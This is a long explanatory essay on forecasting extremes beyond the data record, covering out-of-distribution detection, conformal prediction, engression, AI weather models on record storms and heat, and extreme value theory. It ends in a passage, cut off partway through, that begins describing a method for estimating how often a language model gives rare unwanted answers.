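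An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold. Its developers can set the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of familiar inputs held back from training. That controls the false-alarm rate as long as the familiar inputs keep the same distribution. It does not guarantee that the detector will flag a given share of unfamiliar inputs, because that depends on what those inputs are like.

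In Hein and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 78% of the images of house numbers. Training the network to have low confidence on noise cut this to 12%. But for photographs of other kinds of object, which looked more like the training images, the share accepted stayed at about 71%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. It adds that neural networks often lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification requires, and that researchers have done little to verify detectors in safety-critical settings. This difficulty already affects robotaxis, which have to recognise when to call remote staff for help with a confusing situation, a task Koopman describes as "far from a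 solved problem".

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adds a range to a model's answer and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. Suppose an operator holds back 99 cases, measures the model's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. For 90% coverage, the operator takes the 90th smallest error, *q*, and predicts

*h*(*x*) ± *q*

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its ranges will be wide. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the guarantee can fail if the new case comes from a different distribution.

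In the *x*² example, a ReLU network might have errors of at most 0.01 between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction would give a range of 2.99 to 3.01 at *x* = 2, where the true value is 4. The range is narrow because it is based only on errors between 0 and 1.

A second limitation for rare events is that the guarantee applies only to average coverage. In the compressor log, always predicting "no failure" easily meets a 90% target while missing every failure. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage was not guaranteed for individual classes, and that overall coverage fell short when the mix of classes changed.

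An operator could calibrate on the failures alone, but the log contains only five. With *n* failures, the highest coverage this method can guarantee without including "failure" in every prediction is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 83% for five failures. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would require 99 failures.

Changed conditions can also push coverage far below the target. Coverage falls short when cases from a harder group become more common, according to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025). In the COVID-19 data studied in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage with a 90% target ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% in validation, but from 12% to 100% at test time. Two standard detectors found a shift in every task, so they didn't help distinguish the shifts that severely reduced coverage from the harmless ones.

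The same study tested a method that adjusts its ranges as outcomes arrive. It restored average coverage under severe shift but made the predictions much less informative. Like retraining, the method depends on misses being survivable.

Another repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that these weights depend on the data distribution. Each value of *x* is weighted by its probability density in the new setting divided by its density in the old one. At *x* = 2, the old density is zero, and Shen and Meinshausen point out that the weights then tend to infinity and the correction becomes infeasible.

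*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives a minimum coverage without outcomes from the new setting, but it assumes a limit on how much the inputs in each class have shifted. On three image datasets, the paper's method reduced the loss of coverage by making the prediction sets larger. For an accident with no precedent, someone would have to justify the limit on the shift without having seen the new cases.

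### An assumption that makes extrapolation possible

Shen and Meinshausen proved that a model can sometimes learn a curve beyond its recorded inputs, if random variation enters in the right place. Most regression methods assume that noise is added to the outcome:

*Y* = *g*(*X*) + *η*

Their method, engression, instead relies on noise added to the input before the curve transforms it:

*Y* = *g*(*X* + *η*)

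Suppose a mast records wind speeds of up to 45 metres per second, but the wind at a turbine's blades can be up to 5 metres per second faster or slower. The blades have then been exposed to winds of 50 metres per second, and the resulting loads are logged with mast readings of 45 or less. Engression uses the whole spread of loads at each mast reading to estimate both the curve relating load to wind speed and the noise in the wind speed. A method that learns only the average load discards this information. If the spread in loads came from a faulty load sensor instead, it would contain no information about stronger winds.

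The theorem states that, with unlimited data, engression recovers the true curve up to

*x*_max + *η*_max

which is 50 metres per second here. It assumes that the noise is symmetric, bounded and independent of the recorded input, and that *g* is smooth, curved and always increasing, although increasing near the edge of the data is enough. More noise extends the range, but 55 metres per second remains out of reach.

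Engression extrapolates less far for high loads than for typical ones. If the difference in wind speed is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and +5, engression recovers the median load for mast readings up to 50, the 95th percentile up to 45.5, and the maximum up to 45. Engineers designing a blade to survive would mostly need the 95th percentile and the maximum.

Shen and Meinshausen tested engression on 590 combinations of real data and training range, using pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health. Each test case lay outside the range used for training. After tuning, engression's squared error was more than twice that of the best method in 3% of the combinations, compared with 11% for ordinary linear regression, 25% for a standard neural network and 28% for a tree-based method. The assumption therefore seems useful for real data as well as invented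 examples, although linear regression also did well, which suggests that many of the curves were fairly straight.

When the noise assumption is wrong, engression can revert to a straight line. The proof covers a quadratic curve with noise added to the outcome and data at only two input values. A straight line is often a reasonable guess a short distance beyond the data, but it cannot predict a sudden break. If the wind at the blades had never exceeded 50 metres per second, a blade that snaps at 52 would leave the same log as one that survives.

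## Can AI weather models forecast extremes beyond the record?

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers can test extrapolation on real disasters. They can check every forecast within days, draw on decades of data, and compare AI models with strong physics-based ones. Record heatwaves and hurricanes follow the same physical laws as ordinary weather, so most record-breaking weather is an unseen extreme rather than an event with a new mechanism.

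Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It covers the globe with a grid of about a million points. At six-hour intervals, the years from 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere. As Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain, a neural network *NN* learns to turn one snapshot into a later one:

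**x**(*t* + Δ*t*) = *NN*(**x**(*t*))

Here **x** is the state of the atmosphere and Δ*t* is usually 6 to 24 hours. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. Many scientists doubted that this could work, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an older estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data.

The main alternatives to AI weather models are physics-based systems from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES computes a single detailed forecast from the equations of atmospheric motion. IFS-ENS, an ensemble, computes 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to show the range of weather that could follow. AI models now often beat these systems on average and run thousands of times faster. They still rely partly on physics, though, because ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, and most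 AI models start from conditions that a physics-based system has estimated.

### Removing the strongest storms

The most direct test of extrapolation comes from Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and a lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. The researchers wanted to know whether FourCastNet, an AI model from 2022, could forecast Category 5 storms after learning only from weak ones. They prepared five training sets from ERA5:

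| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics, roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 |
| Rand | The same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without such storms |
| noWP | Snapshots with such storms in the Western Pacific |
| noNA | Snapshots with such storms in the North Atlantic |

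The researchers trained 25 models, five on each set, from different random starting values. Each model took about a week to train on four specialised processors, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. They ran each model from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, so the five models trained on each set produced 5,100 forecasts from a given stage of the storms' development.

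Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, was one of the 20. The Full and Rand models forecast its rapid strengthening, though about a day late, and in almost all of their forecasts its pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every noTC forecast, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In ERA5, the pressure fell to about 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun and colleagues in *SIAM News*.

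The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the noTC models had some skill for the first day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. In forecasts that began a day after the crossing, they predicted that the storm would weaken, even though the starting conditions already contained a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data. Their predictions flattened out near the edge of that data, whereas a network with straight-line pieces might have continued the trend. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

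This error is especially dangerous for a warning service because a forecaster who relied on a noTC model would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong. The ensemble would not have helped, because all of its forecasts for Lee had the same error.

Like noTC, the Rand models were trained on 25% less data than Full, with the same seasonal mix, but their data still included the strong storms. They performed about as well as Full, so the smaller dataset does not explain why noTC failed.

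Full, Rand and noTC were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather and storms of Category 1 or 2, so a weather service comparing average scores would have had little reason to prefer the models that could forecast a Category 5 storm. Full and noTC even forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, probably because a storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

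Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the layer of air near the ground, the inward force from the pressure difference in a tropical cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

*g* · ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

*Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed around it, *g* gravity, and *f* a measure of the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre neither the Full nor the noTC forecasts did, and the Full forecasts were not noticeably better. The Full models still forecast strong storms despite violating the equation, so the violation is probably not the main reason that noTC failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that noTC failed mainly because its training data lacked comparably strong storms.

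The experiment tested one AI model on one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because its code was available and it took much less computing power to train than newer models. They expect the newer models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but they call the wider implications speculative and accept that models might be able to learn other extremes from weaker examples.

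### Learning from other regions

The noTC training data did include very low pressures, since pressure in storms outside the tropics often falls below 988 hPa. These examples didn't help the models, because storms at higher latitudes develop differently from tropical cyclones and can have very low pressure with fairly light winds. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its strongest winds are close to the centre.

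Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The noWP and noNA models forecast strengthening for every storm they were tested on in the ocean missing from their training, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, noWP performed about as well as Full on 3 of 13 storms. FourCastNet must have learned something about cyclones that applies across locations, even though its inputs contained clues to location that could have led it to treat each ocean separately.

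Both versions were still less accurate than Full. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because both versions trained on fewer strong storms. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the snapshots removed from noTC. The North Atlantic accounted for only 9%, so real differences between the oceans may have mattered more there.

The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 may be another example of AI models learning from other regions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a later study by Sun and colleagues of two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. Both forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the maximum for the region in their training data. The study attributes this to "translocation", meaning that the models could apply what they had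 learned from similar events in other parts of the world. Rain that set a record for Dubai was therefore not necessarily outside the range of their global training data.

The Dubai forecast covers a single event, and its success alone does not show which training examples made it possible. The two-ocean experiment is better evidence for transfer between regions because the researchers controlled the training data. Results for other individual events are mixed. In a presentation of their own work, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

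### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, went beyond individual events and looked for every heat, cold and wind record on land outside Antarctica. They divided the land into 244,450 grid cells and used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each cell and calendar month. Any more extreme value in the test year counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

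One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these hundreds of thousands of records came from a smaller number of separate events. Some were not dangerous, since an unusually mild January day also counts as a heat record. With two readings a day, only about one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record, so a model's errors on them would have little effect on its average score.

The researchers compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three AI models were better for wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better than every AI model at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days.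 The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models also predicted too few records, and they tended to miss the same ones. They generally forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and this bias grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records slightly, but much less than the AI models did.

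Zhang and colleagues compare this pattern to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A model that could never forecast above an old record of 40 °C would be at least 1 degree too low on a 41 °C day and at least 5 degrees too low on a 45 °C day. However, many temperatures that set a record in one place are ordinary elsewhere, so a local cap is surprising if AI models can transfer what they learn between regions.

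The choice of reference data could also have affected the comparison. Zhang and colleagues first checked the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions, as is standard. They then used the ECMWF estimate to check both HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for daily forecasting. HRES still did better on records, even though the adapted GraphCast had been trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, including the test year. But switching to the ECMWF estimate raised the number of wind records from 53,345 to 338,235, so what counts as a record depends heavily on the dataset.

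### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred can reward exaggeration. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, and the temperature is 35 °C on 99 days out of 100 and 42 °C on the remaining day. Someone who forecasts 42 °C every day has no error on the record day, while a more careful forecaster may score worse. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether HRES appeared better only because it exaggerated extremes. They reported errors for all weather, which would have been high for a model that constantly forecast extremes. They also compared precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) with recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast), which together account for false alarms and misses. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. They then selected cases by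 the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those where both HRES and the adapted GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, so exaggeration does not seem to explain its advantage.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object instead that the AI models in this comparison were deterministic, meaning they gave one forecast rather than a range. These models were trained to minimise an error that is lowest when the forecast is the average of all possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible outcome.

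Suppose there is a 10% chance of 42 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.6 °C

Even a model that knew these probabilities exactly would not forecast a record, and its forecast would be 5.4 degrees too low if the record occurred. If the possible extreme were 45 °C instead of 42 °C, the model would forecast the average, 36.9 °C, which would be 8.1 degrees too low. The bias grows with the size of the extreme even though the model can extrapolate.

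The same thing happens with physics-based forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, and that its error on records was much lower. These differences came from comparing a single outcome with an average, not from better physics. Some of the gap between HRES and the AI models probably has the same cause. But averaging should matter least at short lead times, when the possible outcomes are close together. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at those lead times, so averaging may not explain all of it.

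Comparing one ensemble with another avoids the problem. Wessel and colleagues tested two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against IFS-ENS on heat over land in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of a record and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Days without a record count too, so exaggeration is costly. In the earlier example, with a record on one day in 100, declaring a certain record every day gives a score of 0.99, while giving a 1% chance every day gives 0.0099. Lower is better.

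For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower (better) than that of IFS-ENS, a physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Records happened about 1.5 times as often as IFS-ENS predicted, but about as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. A standard statistical correction improved IFS-ENS's score by 14%, but it was still worse than the scores of both AI models.

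*Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for four AI ensembles in the same year. Their advantage on heat generally grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, which is hard to explain if their forecasts are capped at that record. The results for wind were more mixed, and some of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The study also found that changing the reference data can reverse the ranking of deterministic models on temperature.

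Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same data. The newer results are fairly strong evidence that these models can outperform the physics-based ensemble on heat records. But both studies cover only 2022, and their records are local, so the models may have learned from similar heat in other places.

### Better tracks, but weak winds

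Probabilistic models have also improved cyclone forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them against IFS-ENS on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned each ensemble's forecast positions into a probability map and scored each map by the probability it assigned to the storm's actual position. The score penalises both wrong paths and overconfidence.

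In the earlier years, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 68% of storms. FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model in the withheld-storm experiment, beat IFS-ENS on 58%. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of storms, and a version of GenCast adapted for daily forecasting beat it on 78%.

The 2025 percentages cover 41 of the 53 storms, because the researchers scored a storm only if every ensemble had enough forecasts in which their software could identify it. They also selected cyclones that had already happened, so the test doesn't show how often the models would predict a cyclone that never forms. The result may not hold against every physics-based system, since Chalumeau and colleagues point to another benchmark in which GEFS, an American physics-based ensemble, predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles did.

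The AI models FGN and GenCast underestimated storms' peak winds in short- and medium-range forecasts, whereas the average error of IFS-ENS stayed within 10%. Both AI models did reproduce much of the relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation for this relationship, which measures how consistently lower pressure goes with stronger wind, was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's own estimate of conditions.

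The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN and GenCast produced storms about as strong as those in ERA5 even after extra training on ECMWF's more detailed data. Chalumeau and colleagues consider this similarity suggestive but do not claim that ERA5 caused the bias. Averaging is a less likely explanation than it is for the deterministic models, because the researchers took the peak wind from each forecast in the ensemble before averaging.

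None of these tests repeats the experiment that withheld storms from the training data. GenCast, for example, was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, which include many cyclones of the same kind and strength as the new storms it was tested on. Many of the test storms were not extreme, since the study included every cyclone that reached Category 1.

Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence that a model can forecast unseen extremes. A version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full data, but it failed completely to forecast their intensity.

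### Which extremes, and which models?

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different kinds of novelty on different generations of model.

| Study | AI models tested | What was new about the test events | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | FourCastNet (2022), deterministic | For noTC, stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data | Failed to forecast their intensity |
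| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi (2022–2023), deterministic | Beyond the local record for the month | Less accurate than HRES |
| Wessel and colleagues | WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 (2024–2025), probabilistic | Beyond the local heat record for the month | Better than IFS-ENS |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (2024–2025), probabilistic | Later storms of a kind already in the training data | Better tracks than IFS-ENS, but weak peak winds |

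Only the noTC experiment tests an extreme with no equally strong example of the same mechanism in the training data. Its negative result is convincing for FourCastNet, but none of these studies has repeated the experiment with a probabilistic model. Training a model to forecast a range of outcomes removes the bias from averaging, but it does not add stronger storms to the data. In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues still listed unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models, but this is not independent confirmation, since Hassanzadeh and Sun worked on both that paper and the noTC study.

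The evidence supports a narrower version of DNV's argument. An event far beyond the local record can still be predictable from data if the same mechanism has produced something comparable elsewhere. Weather researchers can draw such examples from around the world, but the operator of an unusual offshore platform may have none. Even weather researchers have no comparable examples for a storm stronger than any recorded anywhere.

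## Can the statistics of extremes extend a short record?

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often events larger than any on record will occur. Engineers use it to choose the height of a sea wall or the strength of a bridge when they have a few decades of measurements but the structure must withstand much rarer events. The method extends the pattern of the moderately extreme values in the record, using a formula supported by a theorem. Unlike the AI weather models, it does not need examples of comparable events from elsewhere.

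The statistics of extremes can extend a short record only if the record includes a quantity that rises as danger approaches, such as the height of the water at a sea wall. They cannot extend a log that records only whether a compressor failed each week, because it contains no such quantity.

### Excesses over a threshold

Suppose a port has measured the height of the sea for fifty years. An analyst picks a high threshold *u* and studies only how far the water rose above it each time. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that, as the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches the same family of curves for a very wide range of original distributions, much as averages tend to follow a bell curve. The theorem's main condition is that the largest values, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable pattern, and most textbook distributions meet it.

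The family of curves is the generalised Pareto distribution. If *X* is the height of the water, the probability that a flood above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is

*P*(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess. The shape *ξ* determines how quickly larger excesses become rare:

- If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). With a scale of 0.5 metres, every additional 35 centimetres then halves the number of floods.
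- If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy, and floods far above the record are much more likely.
- If *ξ* is negative, the water can never rise above *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|.

Under a related theorem, yearly maxima approach the generalised extreme value distribution, which has the same shape parameter and is also bounded above when that parameter is negative. Climate scientists often use this distribution to model extreme heat.

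Engineers usually express the result as a return level, the height that the water exceeds once in *N* years on average. If the water passes the threshold λ times a year, it does so λ*N* times in *N* years, so the return level is the height that only one of those floods exceeds. Setting the probability above to 1/(λ*N*) and solving for the height gives

*z*_N = *u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) · [(λ*N*)^*ξ* − 1]

or *u* + *σ* ln(λ*N*) if the shape is zero. A 10,000-year level is not a promise of 10,000 safe years. If nothing changes, the water has about a 1% chance of exceeding it during the next century.

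### A sea wall for 10,000 years

Suppose the threshold is 5 metres, the scale is 0.5 metres, and the water passes the threshold twice a year. The return levels then depend only on the shape:

| Return period | Shape −0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.3 m | 5.3 m | 5.4 m |
| 10 years | 6.3 m | 6.5 m | 6.7 m |
| 100 years | 7.1 m | 7.6 m | 8.5 m |
| 10,000 years | 8.1 m | 10.0 m | 13.5 m |

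The three curves are almost the same where data are plentiful, but they differ by more than 5 metres where the engineer needs an answer. With a shape parameter of −0.1, the water can never rise above a wall 10 metres high. With a shape of zero, it overtops the wall about once in 11,000 years, and with a shape of 0.1, about once in 500 years.

When the curve is fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, the standard error of the shape *ξ* is about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of exceedances. Fifty years of data contain about 100 exceedances. If the best estimate of the shape is zero, its standard error is about 0.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which includes all three values in the table. The standard error of the 10,000-year level is about 2 metres. For a shape of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, the record would need 400 exceedances,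 or 200 years of measurements.

The highest flood on record is also not enough to tell which of the three shapes is right. They give 50-year levels of 6.8, 7.3 and 7.9 metres, but the highest flood in any 50 years varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres.

The theory is still much better than counting. If the water has never reached 10 metres in 50 years, the rule of three shows only that it does so less often than about once in 17 years. With the scale above and a shape as high as 0.2, the water would reach 10 metres about once in 120 years. This estimate is better because it uses the sizes of all 100 exceedances, not just the fact that none reached 10 metres, but it depends on the fitted curve continuing beyond the record.

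### What the method assumes

The first requirement is that the extremes come from a single process that does not change over time. If the average sea level rose by half a metre in the example with a shape of zero, floods of any given height above the old threshold would become 2.7 times as common, and the 10,000-year flood would become a 3,700-year flood. An analyst can let the parameters change over time, but then has to estimate that change from the same short record.

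Extrapolating from a short record also assumes that unrecorded extremes have the same causes as recorded ones. Suppose winter storms produced every flood in the record, but a hurricane reaches the port about once a century and raises the water to 9 metres. A 50-year record has a 61% chance of containing no hurricane. A curve fitted to such a record would describe only winter storms, however well it matched the data.

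Exceedances should also be close to independent. A single storm can push the water above the threshold at four high tides in a row, and counting these as four floods would make the record look more informative than it is. Analysts usually keep only the peak of each storm. This doesn't remove slower dependence, such as a run of stormy winters.

Finally, the threshold has to be high enough for the theorem's approximation to hold, yet low enough to leave some data. A bell curve, for example, has no upper bound, and its shape parameter approaches zero as the threshold rises. But just above two standard deviations, its tail resembles a generalised Pareto curve with a shape of about −0.16, which would make values above 4.7 standard deviations impossible. At three standard deviations the apparent shape is still about −0.09, and only a seventeenth as many observations remain. A fitted upper bound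 may therefore result from a threshold that was too low rather than from a real physical limit.

### An impossible heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave struck the north-western United States and western Canada. Temperatures reached 47 °C in Portland, 42 °C in Seattle and 49 °C in Lytton, British Columbia (Bercos‐Hickey, O’Brien and Wehner, 2022, *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*). The heat broke earlier records by up to 5 °C and killed hundreds of people.

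Within weeks, Philip and Kew, with colleagues in the World Weather Attribution initiative, analysed how climate change had affected the heatwave. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the region's yearly maximum temperatures from 1950 to 2020, allowing for warming over that period. The 2021 temperature was above the upper bound of the fitted distribution, so its probability under that distribution was zero.

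They then added 2021 to the data and fitted the curve again, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years. This was a practical choice, and they acknowledged its limitations, but it meant that the estimate of the event's probability depended partly on the event itself.

Bercos-Hickey and colleagues repeated the analysis for individual weather stations. At most stations, the 2021 temperature again exceeded the expected upper bound, so the estimated return period was infinite. Adding 2021 raised the bounds, but the new curves fitted the other years poorly. A standard test of fit generally gave *p*-values above 0.2 without 2021 and below 0.05 with it. The researchers concluded that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution.

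The poor fit is good evidence against simply adding the new year, but the *p*-values above 0.2 mean only that the test did not reject the earlier curves. A curve can fit 71 summers well and still have the wrong upper bound, because the bound is very sensitive to the shape parameter. Suppose the threshold is 35 °C and the scale is 2 °C. A shape of −0.2 then puts the bound at 45 °C, and a shape of −0.1 puts it at 55 °C. With about 70 exceedances, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so a 10-degree difference in the bound could easily be chance. An estimated bound is therefore weak grounds for calling a higher temperature impossible unless its uncertainty is taken into account.

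### What made it so hot?

The weather behind the heatwave is fairly well understood. An area of high pressure stayed over the region for several days, and the air beneath it sank, compressed and warmed. The skies were clear near the longest day of the year, and winds from the land kept cool sea air away. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, add that the air had already warmed over the Pacific, where water vapour released heat as it condensed. Much of Washington and Oregon was also in severe drought, and dry ground cools less through evaporation.

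Researchers disagree about how new the 2021 heatwave was. Bercos‐Hickey and colleagues consider its combination of high pressure and an unusual plume of moist air very rare, if not unique. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) emphasises that earlier heatwaves had similar ingredients, several of which were exceptionally strong in 2021. The heatwave therefore falls between an unseen extreme and a new-mechanism event. The distinction matters because researchers might have anticipated stronger versions of familiar ingredients by analysing the old data better, but not a combination that had never occurred.

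Global warming explains only part of the 5 °C margin by which some records fell. Bercos‐Hickey and colleagues simulated the heatwave with and without global warming and found that warming added about 0.8 to 1 °C, while Philip and Kew's statistical analysis gave about 2 °C. But a small shift in temperature can greatly change how often an extreme occurs. *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully*, an article on the US government site climate.gov, reports model experiments in which another 0.8 °C of global warming would turn a once-in-a-millennium heatwave into one that happens once or twice a decade. The 1,000-year return period would then apply only to the climate of 2021.

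Another explanation is that temperatures in the region have a heavier upper tail than the fitted curves allowed. McKinnon and Simpson (2022) point out in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?* that summer temperatures there are skewed towards heat, so hot extremes are more likely than under a bell curve. In a climate model, anomalies as large as those of 2021 occurred only about once in 100,000 years. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to Portland's temperatures and found a heavy tail and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years for the 2021 heatwave.

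| Analysis | Data and method | Estimated return period |
|---|---|---|
| Philip and Kew | Regional average, fitted without 2021 | Infinite |
| Philip and Kew | Regional average, fitted with 2021 | About 1,000 years |
| Bercos‐Hickey and colleagues | Single stations, fitted without 2021 | Infinite at most stations |
| *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* | Portland, generalised Pareto fit | 300 to 1,000 years |
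| McKinnon and Simpson | Climate model, places with similar temperature statistics | About 100,000 years |

These figures are not directly comparable, since a single city can be hotter than a regional average. Still, some of the fits have an upper bound and another has a heavy tail, so even the sign of the shape parameter differs between them. The sea-wall example suggests that this is to be expected with a few decades of data.

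### Borrowing data from neighbouring stations

Zhang, Risser and colleagues argue that the earlier analyses wasted information. A single station's record omits heatwaves that narrowly missed the station, and a regional average hides large differences between coast, valley and mountain. They fitted one model to the summer maxima of 438 stations from 1950 to 2020, leaving out 2021. The model pooled information about long-term climate across neighbouring stations and accounted for one heatwave affecting many stations at once. Otherwise, 438 readings from the same heatwave would count as 438 separate pieces of evidence. The model also included greenhouse gases, drought, El Niño and urban growth.

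Its central estimate of the upper bound was above the 2021 temperature at more than 96% of stations, a large improvement over the single-station curves. This suggests that the old records contained more information about the danger than those curves captured.

It is weaker evidence that the model could have predicted the risk. An upper bound above the observed temperature means only that the event was possible, and a model with no upper bound would score 100%. To plan for such heat, a city needs to know whether to expect it once in 500 years or once in 50,000. The researchers also designed the model after the heatwave exposed the problem, and one of its inputs was the average drought index for June to August, which nobody could have known in full before the heatwave in late June.

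By contrast, forecast centres predicted the heatwave well several days ahead, as Zhang, Risser and colleagues note. The centres' physics-based models started from the weather already developing, so they did not have to estimate how often such weather occurs. A forecast like this helps a hospital prepare for the weekend, but it comes too late for someone deciding how much heat a power station should withstand.

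### Forecasting what a language model will rarely do

Researchers have recently used extreme value theory to test language models. A developer might test a chatbot on a few thousand queries before users send it billions, so a failure that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

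Jones and colleagues needed a quantity that rises as danger approaches, which a record of answers labelled only safe or unsafe does not provide. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. They call the chance of the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A test can measure this probability even if no answer has yet shown that behaviour.

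Their forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test queries, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer from the model's outputs.
2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
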